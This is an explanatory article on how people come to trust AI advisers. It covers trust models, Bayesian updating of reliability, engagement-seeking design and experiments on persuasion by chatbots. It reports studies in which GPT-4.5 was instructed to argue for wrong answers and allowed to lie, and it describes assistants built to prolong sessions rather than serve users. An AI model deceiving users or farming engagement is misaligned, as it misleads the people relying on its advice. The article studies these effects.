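# Trust in AI advice, and how users judge whether an assistant serves them or keeps them engaged

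## What it means to trust an AI adviser

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for advice on health, money and personal matters. Trust in an assistant is a user's willingness to depend on it when a mistake would harm them. It rests on the belief that the assistant's answers are usually right (trust in competence) and the belief that the people who build and run it do so to serve the user's interest (trust in motive). Scholars of management and engineering studied both beliefs long before chatbots existed, in dealings between people and in the use of machines such as autopilots, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

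Suppose a woman has $5,000 in a savings account that pays 3 percent and owes more than that on a car loan at 7 percent. She asks an AI assistant whether to use the savings to pay down the loan. The assistant recommends that she keep some money in reserve, ask the lender about early-repayment fees and put the rest toward the loan, since every $1,000 she moves saves her about $40 a year. This advice is sound, and she can check it with a calculator and a call to the lender. The assistant also offers to draw up a month-by-month budget that would clear the loan sooner. The budget might save her more interest, or she might spend twenty minutes typing in grocery bills for a table she never uses. The offer is harder to judge than the advice because she can't see whether the company designed it to help borrowers or to keep them using the assistant.

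### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard account of trust comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability is essential because a person with nothing to lose doesn't need to trust. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news from him.

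Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three perceived qualities of the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with its data but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the extent to which she believes the other party keeps to principles she finds acceptable. By this definition, a party that puts profit above all else lacks integrity unless the truster accepts that principle, even if the party follows it consistently.

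Ability corresponds to trust in competence, while benevolence and integrity together make up most of trust in motive. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that the truster sees as acting of their own will. Whether a chatbot qualifies is debatable, but the company behind it clearly does, because its staff train the model, write its standing instructions and choose which results count as success. For an AI assistant, trust in motive is therefore mainly trust in the company, and the assistant's behaviour is evidence about that company.

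People want an adviser to be both competent and open about conflicts of interest. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75 percent of US adults consider medical training extremely or very important in the people who give them health information, and 73 percent say the same of openness about conflicts of interest.

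The qualities are related, but Mayer and colleagues stressed that each can vary independently. They imagined an employee choosing a mentor who is highly able and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to her. She might not tell this mentor about her mistakes, because the mentor might use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A user who tells an assistant about her debts takes much the same risk.

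A run of good answers is strong evidence that an AI adviser is competent, but weak evidence that the company behind it is trying to serve the user. A company that cared only about the length of conversations would still need good answers, because few people return to an adviser that gives them bad advice about a loan. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user starts out thinking it equally likely that the company wants to serve her or to prolong her sessions, and that answers would be right 90 percent of the time in the first case and 85 percent in the second. By Bayes' rule, one right answer raises her confidence that the company wants to serve her from 50 percent to 51.4 percent. Ten right answers in a row, if they are independent, raise it only to about 64 percent. She would learn more from situations in which the two kinds of company behave differently, such as when she already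 has what she came for.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See applied this account to machines. They replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). They argued that people infer one from another. Good performance suggests a sound process, and understanding the process can suggest what the designers intended. Chatbot users see the answers but little of the process that produced them, so the middle step is mostly missing. The maker's purpose may also differ from the user's. A pilot and the maker of an autopilot both want the aircraft to land safely, but the maker of a consumer chatbot may want the user to come back tomorrow whether or not she has a reason to.

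Lee and See also separated trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude. Reliance is behaviour: in the case of advice, whether the user follows it, weighs it or ignores it. Between the two stand workload, time, effort and the user's confidence in her own judgement. An operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on. Someone with a feverish child at two in the morning may follow a chatbot's advice without much trusting it, because nobody else is awake. (Lee and See read the "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' definition as an intention, one step nearer to behaviour than an attitude. For present purposes the difference is small, provided that nobody treats following advice as proof of trust.)

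Calibration is the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Lee and See gave examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so did not benefit from them. For an AI adviser, calibration in practice is how well a user's reliance on the assistant matches how often it is right.

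A user who places the same moderate trust in every answer may be about right on average but trust the bad answers too much and the good ones too little. Lee and See used the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity for whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A person whose trust is highly specific might trust an assistant to convert a recipe but not to advise on drug interactions. She could still be wrong about why a reply ended with an offer, because she can know where an assistant is accurate without knowing whose interest it serves.

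### Weight on advice

Psychologists measure reliance with the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, first estimates some quantity alone, such as the population of a city. She then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. To learn whether people treat software differently from human experts, researchers can show everyone the same advice and change only the label on it. The usual measure is

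weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 130, the judge has moved 30 of the 40 units between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 30/40 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway to it, and 1 that she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Judges also sometimes overshoot the advice or move away from it, which produces weights above 1 or below 0 that researchers have to decide how to handle.

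Whether 0.75 is a good weight depends on who tends to be right. If the true figure was 140, the judge should have moved further. If it was 104, she turned an error of 4 into an error of 26. One question cannot settle the matter, but many can. Suppose that neither judge nor adviser leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. The weight that minimises the average squared error is then

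best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

so 0.75 is exactly right when the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's. An experimenter who knows the true answers can estimate this best weight and compare it with the weight people actually give, which turns calibration into a number.

A high weight on advice may reflect a judge's doubts about herself more than faith in the adviser. The measure also requires numerical answers, which many of the questions people bring to chatbots don't have. For a choice such as the car loan, researchers must instead count how often people switch to the recommended option. The basic experiment also leaves out the adviser's motive, since the adviser gives one estimate and gains nothing if the judge stays longer.

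### Engagement and user benefit

Engagement is measured use, such as messages sent, minutes spent and days returned. A company can get these figures from its logs, but the logs don't record user benefit, which is what the user gains by her own considered standard, minus the time she spent. The woman with the car loan adds the same amount to engagement whether she sticks to the budget or never opens it again, but she benefits in the first case and loses twenty minutes in the second.

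Engagement-seeking behaviour, which critics also call engagement farming, gets people to use an assistant for longer or more often without a matching benefit to them. A teaser ending, which hints at withheld information so that the user sends another message, usually counts as engagement-seeking. An offer that helps most of the people who accept it does not count, even though it lengthens conversations.

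The amount people use an assistant is not enough to tell whether they value it or have formed a habit they regret. Two people might each spend forty minutes a day with the same assistant and have similar usage logs. One uses it to clear invoices for her small business and would gladly spend the time again. The other picks up his phone in bed to ask one question, and most nights wishes he had stopped after that. Usage can also understate how useful an assistant is, because one that settles a question in one reply gets less use than one that takes five.

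Even so, continued use is easily mistaken for approval. In Wits University's *Trust*, a magazine feature from August 2026, the computer scientist Steven James treats continued conversation with a chatbot as a sign that the user clearly enjoys it, and one that reinforces whatever the chatbot is doing. A Pew Research Center (2026) survey of American chatbot users gives some reason for caution. In it, 49 percent use a chatbot at least once a day, but only 36 percent enjoy it a great deal or a fair amount. While 61 percent think chatbots help their productivity, 16 percent think they help their happiness. The published totals do not show whether the daily users are also the ones who enjoy it, but they do show that frequency, enjoyment and perceived help are different quantities. Perceived help is itself only a person's quick impression of her benefit.

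### How many people use chatbots, and how many trust them

Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent use AI chatbots, with 24 percent using them daily. In August 2024, 33 percent had ever used one, though *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes that the question's wording has changed since then. Advice is a substantial part of this use. Among all adults, 20 percent use chatbots for medical advice and 10 percent for emotional support or advice.

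In the same data, Pew released no question on whether users trust the answers they get. The closest figure on competence is from people who do not use chatbots, 45 percent of whom give distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. The closest figure on motive is the 59 percent of adults who have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, though "responsibly" covers much more than serving users. That group must overlap with the 49 percent of adults who use chatbots, because the two percentages add up to 108. At least 8 percent of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, therefore use chatbots while having little or no confidence in the companies.

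In October 2025, Pasquini and colleagues found that 22 percent of US adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Only 18 percent of those users rated the information extremely or very accurate, as Healthcare Dive reported from the same survey, compared with 65 percent for information from health care providers. In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 47 percent of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful. The two surveys are eight months apart and define users differently, so the 18 and 47 percent figures are only roughly comparable, but it makes sense that people would find an answer helpful without being sure it is correct.

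American attitudes may also be a poor guide to those elsewhere. The *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), by the commercial polling firm Morning Consult, finds that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini is rising in nearly every market the firm tracks, and that distrust is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

The largest recent international survey, conducted for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's 2026 Digital News Report, covers news, which is narrower than advice. It included almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to the University of Oxford, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 20 percent of respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 percent who trust news in general. Among people who already use chatbots, 44 percent trust news from them. Using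 chatbots may have built that extra trust, or people inclined to trust them may have started using them first, and a single round of questions cannot show which.

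## How trust changes with repeated use

The Reuters Institute's survey left open whether using a chatbot builds trust in it. Experiments can get closer to an answer, because researchers control how often the adviser is right and then record what people do with its next piece of advice. Statistics offers a simple standard for what people should do with that advice, which helps in judging their responses.

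### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a user comes to an assistant as though she had already seen it give *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. She then sees *s* more right answers and *f* more wrong ones. If every answer tells her equally much, the reliability she should expect of the next one is

expected reliability = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model. The starting counts represent whatever shaped her opinion beforehand, such as advertising, a friend's recommendation or years of using a search engine, so they need not come from real answers. The ratio of *a* to *b* measures how good she thinks the assistant is, and their sum measures how sure she is of that opinion.

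A user who starts as if she had seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones expects 80 percent of answers to be right. After four errors in a row, she expects 57 percent (8/14), so she still thinks the assistant is right more often than not. A user who starts at 2 and 2 expects 50 percent, and the same four errors lower that to 25 percent (2/8). A user who starts at 40 and 10 expects 80 percent, like the first user, but four errors lower that only to 74 percent (40/54). All three reason correctly, but they disagree after seeing the same errors because they began with different expectations or were more or less sure of them.

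The arithmetic depends on the user learning from a source other than the assistant which answers were wrong. Without this ground-truth feedback, *s* and *f* stay at zero, and the user who started at 80 percent stays there whether the assistant has since been right every time or never. If she counts every answer that nobody contradicts as a success, four errors raise her trust to 12/14, or 86 percent, when it should have fallen.

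The formula also assumes that the assistant is equally reliable on every question and over time. A user who asks about both recipes and drug interactions should keep separate counts for each, and should give her old counts less weight when the company replaces the model. The counts measure only trust in competence, because a wrong answer adds one to *f* whatever its cause.

### Five conversations with an adviser

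Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how a track record affects reliance in four experiments, whose hypotheses they registered in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and gave their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that students got about half of them right, no better than guessing. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down, though only 19 percent of the students in a trial run chose that answer.)

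Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether they switched to its answer.

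In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Exploratory figures for questions on which student and adviser had disagreed show that trust in the advisers diverged over the first four conversations. The adviser that was always right persuaded 80 percent of students in the first conversation and 95 percent in the fourth. The share persuaded fell from 77 to 54 percent for the adviser that was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 percent for the one that was always wrong.

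For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that the student had been very unsure about. Even when the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, 61 percent of students switched to its answer. Some of them would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − c)/2, where *c* is the student's confidence, so a student who is certain never switches and one with no idea switches half the time. Average confidence on these questions was only 21 percent, so about 40 percent of students would be expected to switch by chance, well below the 61 percent who did.

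Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the advisers' track records no longer made a difference. The good, mixed and bad advisers persuaded 90, 88 and 89 percent of students in the final conversation, and persuasion rates showed no consistent trend over the earlier conversations.

Because the researchers ran these two experiments at different times, the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It was also a harder test, because in the fifth conversation the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent. With feedback, the adviser persuaded 67 percent of students if it had been right so far and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures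 were 38 and 48 percent. That ten-point gap is small enough to be chance, so the adviser's track record had no detectable effect without feedback.

The table gives the share of participants who took the adviser's answer in the final conversation. A dash marks a condition not included in the experiment.

| Experiment in Jones and colleagues | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
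|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on a question the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, on a question the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, on the student's surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, on the student's surest correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, with GPT-5 as adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, with a human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

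The 67 percent gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of because an adviser with a good record argued against it. Relying on the adviser was reasonable given that record, but it left the students badly exposed to the first error. Even when users have good reason to believe an assistant is usually right, that belief doesn't help them identify its mistakes.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and then falls rather than grows. In the learning model, too, trust that starts at 80 percent rises only six points after four confirmed successes but falls 23 after four errors. In Experiment 3, however, feedback was associated with a rise in persuasion from 38 to 67 percent when the adviser was good, about as large as the fall from 48 to 21 percent when the adviser was bad. Confirming an adviser's record may therefore add a good deal of trust when people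 already hold a firm view.

Participants without feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, it persuaded 84 percent if it argued for the truth and 57 percent if it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who resisted a false claim did not go on to trust the adviser less, perhaps because they were not sure enough of themselves to conclude that it was unreliable.

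Participants' own knowledge was also a weak substitute for feedback. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points when the participant was 90 percent confident in her first answer, but only about one point when she was 50 percent confident. People mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and that is when they are worst at spotting a false answer. Even high confidence was unreliable, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

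### Human and machine advisers

In Experiment 4, the researchers recruited American adults online, paired each with either GPT-5 or another participant acting as adviser, and gave them feedback after every conversation. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent of the time with human advisers. A good record also helped GPT-5 far more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people after four right answers and 55 percent after a mixed record. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

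This is weak evidence that people prefer machines as such. The researchers referred to both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realized it was an AI, but 53 percent of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and the researchers randomly assigned them an answer to argue for. Their typical message was a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, against about 5 percent for GPT-5. One told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may give an adviser little credit for being right for an obviously bad reason, which would explain why a good record helped the human advisers so little. Human experts, such as doctors or accountants, might have done much better.

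### Mistakes and deception

After the five conversations, students in Experiment 1 rated how often the adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings matched its record well, averaging 3.0 for the adviser that had been right in all four opening conversations, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the one that had been wrong. But they could not tell why it had made false statements. When they rated two possible explanations, that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer, the ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 for the adviser that had been wrong and just as close together for the other two.

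The bad adviser was instructed to give wrong answers, and the same model could answer the questions correctly when asked plainly. But its record alone gave students little evidence that the errors were deliberate. An adviser that guessed would get four two-choice questions in a row wrong about one time in sixteen, so the errors were some evidence of deception. An honest adviser with the usual misconceptions about floating canoes could also get several wrong, however. The students' even ratings were therefore reasonable, and a real user would usually have less evidence than they did.

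In Experiment 3, participants who received no feedback rated the bad adviser as more deceptive than the good one, but it persuaded them no less often. Students in Experiment 1 gave the bad adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its final answer. Both results fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

Repeated use of an AI assistant does little to test users' trust in its motives. Jones and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that steers customers toward particular products. A customer who discovers that it recommended a poor vacuum cleaner may think it made an honest mistake, trust its knowledge slightly less, and still assume it is on her side.

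### How far the experiments reach

The students in Experiments 1 to 3 all attended one American university, and their average age was about 21. Experiment 4 drew on a broader group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that a track record makes no difference without feedback comes only from students. Participants earned nothing for correct answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, but people who received feedback also relied more on GPT-5 when it had the better track record.

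Participants answered quiz questions and had little at stake. In Experiment 1, they had five conversations in one sitting, each typically lasting about a minute. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so they don't know how many participants went back to their first answer the next day. Real users may have hundreds of conversations over years, with partial feedback from sources they only partly trust.

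An adviser that is always wrong is also an extreme case. Commercial assistants err far less often, and most of their errors are unintended. Lower error rates make learning harder in one respect, because a user whose assistant errs on average once in twenty answers has few errors to learn from, even if someone checks every answer for her. The adviser with the mixed record in Experiment 2 persuaded 88 percent of students without feedback. It is probably the closest to ordinary use, though it too erred far more often than a good assistant would.

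### Who updates and who does not

Seeing whether an assistant was right helps users only if they adjust their trust in response. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 American adults through 30 rounds each with a simulated assistant. The assistant checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, and the researchers fixed its accuracy on these tasks at 30, 60 and 90 percent. In each round, participants chose between the assistant's answer and their own, saw the correct answer, and then reported how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

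To compare these reports with the learning model, the researchers needed each person's starting counts, a and b. Before each task they asked what she expected of the assistant now, what she would expect after one right answer and what she would expect after one wrong answer. In the model, the last two figures differ by 1/(a + b + 1). Someone who starts at 8 and 2 would give about 82 and 73 percent, and from that gap of one eleventh the researchers could work out that her counts add up to ten. Someone with firmer opinions would give two figures closer together. Some people's answers did not fit the model, and for 30 percent of the task blocks the researchers assumed a total of ten in their main analysis, so the model's predictions are partly based on a guess.

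On average, people's opinions moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the model. People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the assistant at the end of one task, they started the next task three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational choice, which seems too strict, since skill at grammar is some evidence of skill at travel planning. But in this experiment the carried-over opinions were misleading. Someone who went straight from the grammar task to the picture questions would start with low expectations, even though the assistant would be right on nine out of ten picture questions.

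In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same researchers break down the data behind the "half as far" average. After feedback, people's reported beliefs did not change at all 67.3 percent of the time. When the reports did change, they moved 95 percent as far as the model prescribes. The average therefore combines many rounds with no visible change and fewer rounds in which people adjusted by about the right amount. The "gate" is the step between seeing feedback and changing the report.

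Surprise had the largest effect on whether people changed their reported trust at all. Take a person who expects the assistant to be right 90 percent of the time. A right answer differs from her expectation by 10 points and a wrong one by 90. The researchers' estimate implies that, other things being equal, her odds of changing her report are about 2.9 times as high after the wrong answer as after the right one. When outcomes were equally surprising, people still changed their reports slightly more often after errors than after successes. They may react more strongly to failure, or those near the top of the scale may have had little room to raise their ratings.

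Familiarity with AI, enjoyment of effortful thinking, a general tendency to trust automation, self-confidence, and accuracy at the task did not predict whose reports would stay the same throughout a task. People whose reports never changed over the 30 rounds had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. Their initial estimates were also about as accurate, off by an average of 29.5 points compared with 30.5 for the rest. By the end of the task, their average error was still 29.5 points, while everyone else's had fallen to 21.1.

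In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but self-rated experts in physics, logic or probability were not. The two findings are compatible because weighing an argument and revising how reliable you think someone is are different skills.

A person whose report is unchanged may still have learned something. Her trust may have shifted from 80 to 78 without her moving the slider, or she may have grown tired of adjusting it after the twentieth round. If people report only their larger changes, an analysis restricted to reports that changed will make them look more responsive than they are. Biswas and colleagues show that an average rate of learning describes most users poorly in most rounds, but they do not claim to have found a mental switch that turns learning on and off.

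### What happens over months

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sittings, but *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 percent, and by the last survey every respondent used ChatGPT. The share who routinely thought first, then searched the internet, then asked ChatGPT and then worked further on the result rose from 14.3 to 39.1 percent.

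Respondents' ability to check AI's answers did not keep pace. Each survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest to 47.8 percent on the hardest, where respondents overestimated their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They used AI most for problems they considered difficult, and by the final survey they were less confident that they could prove an answer to such problems correct. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of working with AI has shifted from producing an answer to verifying one.

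The surveys were too small to support firm conclusions. They reached 21, 36 and 23 people, some of whom joined or left along the way, and the researchers had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. The number of people using AI daily rose from 11 to 22. AI use was growing in many places at the time, so the surveys can't establish that six months of practice with the tools caused any of the changes. They do show that almost everyone in a group can come to use an assistant while members grow less sure that they can check its answers. A company couldn't tell from rising use in its logs whether trust had become better founded.

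Professionals who see the results of their work may be better able to judge an AI system's advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they knew its flaws. Their trust also depended on transparency, the system's consistency and their own values. A planner who knows where a system goes wrong can allow for its errors, so her trust may be sounder than that of someone who has never noticed one.

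### Early errors, late errors and recovery

In the learning model, the order of right and wrong answers doesn't affect a user's final estimate. Take the user who starts at 8 and 2 and sees ten right answers and one wrong one. Her final estimate is 18/21, or 86 percent, whenever the error occurs. An early error causes a larger immediate drop. If it comes first, her estimate falls from 80 to 73 percent before climbing, whereas if it comes last, her estimate falls from 90 to 86 percent.

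People respond to the order in which they see evidence, but not in one consistent direction. Biswas and colleagues review work showing that people sometimes give too much weight to the earliest evidence and sometimes to the latest. In their own data, people changed their reported beliefs slightly more often in the first three rounds of a task (about 37 percent of the time) than afterwards (29 to 33 percent), which suggests that early evidence has somewhat more influence. De Jong cites experiments by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, in which the timing of errors affected trust. These findings are not enough to support a general rule that early errors reduce trust more than late ones.

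Early errors can also do lasting harm because a disappointed user may leave. Suppose someone starts with the equivalent of two right answers and two errors, then sees two more errors, so the accuracy she expects falls to 33 percent. If she only uses assistants that she expects to be right at least half the time, she stops there. Ten right answers would have brought her to 12/16, or 75 percent, but she never sees them. Someone who trusts an assistant too much may eventually be corrected if feedback arrives, because she keeps using it, while someone who trusts it too little may stop before she sees evidence that would change her mind. This may also partly explain why current users report more trust than other people, since those with bad early experiences have left.

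Trust recovers slowly after errors, even in a perfectly rational user. After four errors lower her trust from 80 to 57 percent, she needs sixteen right answers in a row to get back to 80, because (8 + 16)/(14 + 16) = 0.8. A user whose trust stood at *r* needs r/(1 − r) right answers to make up for each error. That is four at 80 percent and nineteen at 95 percent, so the more she trusted the assistant before the errors, the longer she takes to regain that trust.

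*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found in experiments that as few as five badly calibrated AI predictions, especially confident ones that turned out wrong, lowered trust over many later interactions and made people work less well with the system. When the system was unreliable for only one type of question, people lowered their trust for that type, as a sensible user should. Lasting distrust after five errors need not be an overreaction, since someone who expected the system to be right 80 percent of the time would need to see twenty right answers to return to that estimate.

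A single bad experience can reduce trust more than it should. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback generally raised trust in an accurate system over time. But when users followed the system's advice and it turned out worse than their own judgement, they trusted it less on the next task and were less accurate. The system still predicted better than they did on average, so relying on it less was a mistake. The analysis was exploratory and concerned numerical predictions rather than conversation.

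Apologies and explanations can help trust recover faster, at least with robots. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot that explained itself after breaking people's trust nearly regained its earlier trust score, reaching 7.89 by the end of the session, compared with 6.21 for one that gave no explanation. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment on construction-style tasks. After the robot failed and apologised, people's ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but their belief in its competence recovered only partly.

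Both experiments involved physical robots, and a chatbot may affect people differently. Still, it seems right that trust only partly recovered. An apology doesn't indicate whether the next answer will be correct, so it should not add to the count of successes. An explanation could deserve some credit if the user learns from it which kinds of question to avoid.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

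Research on software advisers before chatbots seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms the human alternative. Biswas and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a few visible errors reduce trust by more than the learning model would justify. A common explanation, which *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeats, is that people expect algorithms to be perfect and have little tolerance for their mistakes.

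Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people give more weight to the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect called algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises their experiments, in which people estimated something from a picture and forecast the popularity of songs and the outcome of romantic matches. Researchers had expected people to be averse to the algorithm's advice on romantic matches, but people preferred it there too. The preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's.

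Much of the conflict between findings of aversion and appreciation disappears when the studies' comparisons are considered together. Aversion, in Dietvorst and colleagues' sense, follows visible errors, while appreciation can appear before users have seen any. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment were willing to take an AI's advice at the start and became less willing as they watched it fail, which partly fits both findings. They did not show strong aversion, though, since most of them still followed the bad adviser at the end.

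Trust in an algorithm also depends on the human alternative. People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger but still prefer their own judgement to the algorithm's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that the way researchers describe the human and the algorithm changes how competent each seems, which could lead people to prefer either one. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the relevant field, who have more reason to trust their own judgement. So people probably have no fixed attitude to algorithms, and their choices depend on which mistakes they have seen the system make and whom they could ask instead.

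### When feedback is late, mixed or absent

Users can test some advice quickly. A programmer can run the code an assistant has written, and a cook who asks how to rescue a curdled sauce will know within minutes whether the advice worked. With repeated use, people can get a reasonable sense of how often the assistant is right on such questions. Even here the feedback may be incomplete, as when the code runs but contains a security flaw that nobody notices for a year.

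Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on many other questions, including those about finances, diet and careers, tends to come late. The woman who asked about her car loan can confirm the interest saving with a calculator the same afternoon, but she won't know whether she kept enough in reserve until something expensive breaks. By then she may have forgotten what the assistant recommended, and the company may have replaced the model. Users can avoid the wait by checking a sample of answers against another source, where one exists.

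Users get feedback on job applications and business decisions, but it has several possible causes. Someone who lets an assistant rewrite his CV and gets no interviews cannot tell whether the CV was bad or forty better candidates applied. If he does get an interview, the rewrite may not be the reason. In the learning model, he doesn't know whether to add one to *s* or to *f*, and he can choose whichever suits the opinion he already holds.

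Users may never find out for certain whether an assistant was right about a historical, political or personal question. A man who asks an assistant how to answer an angry message from his sister will see how she replies, but not how she would have responded to a different message or a phone call. If they make up, he may well credit the assistant and ask it again the next time they quarrel.

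## How confidence, length, warmth and agreement affect trust

A user who can't check an answer can still weigh its argument, which helps a little if she knows the subject. She can also judge it by how confident, detailed and friendly it sounds, and by whether it agrees with her. People judge human advisers by the same signs, with some justification, because a plumber who knows nothing about boilers will usually hesitate or run out of things to say. But a language model can write several fluent paragraphs about a boiler whether or not its diagnosis is right.

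A cue such as "I'm not sure" helps users judge an answer only if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and writes "I'm not sure" in 60 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. An answer with the phrase then has a 40 percent chance of being right, and an answer without it has a 90 percent chance. If the assistant instead used the phrase at random in 30 percent of its answers, both chances would be 80 percent, and a user who ignored the hedged answers would miss advice as reliable as the rest.

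### Confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the answers it rates as more probable tend to be right more often. Users rarely see these probabilities. They see an explanation in words, which leaves out much of this information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss by comparing the probability a model gave its answer (model confidence) with a reader's estimate, from the words alone, of the chance that the answer was right (human confidence).

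In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. To see how well confidence matched accuracy, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated

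calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a reader's confidence averages 90 percent on a quarter of the answers, and 60 percent of those are right. Her confidence averages 70 percent on the rest, and 65 percent of those are right. Her calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5, or about 11 percentage points.

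For all three models, readers' confidence in the answers matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. On the exam questions, it arose mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. Readers were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models were more confident in the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 59 to 60 percent for readers and 50 percent for guessing.

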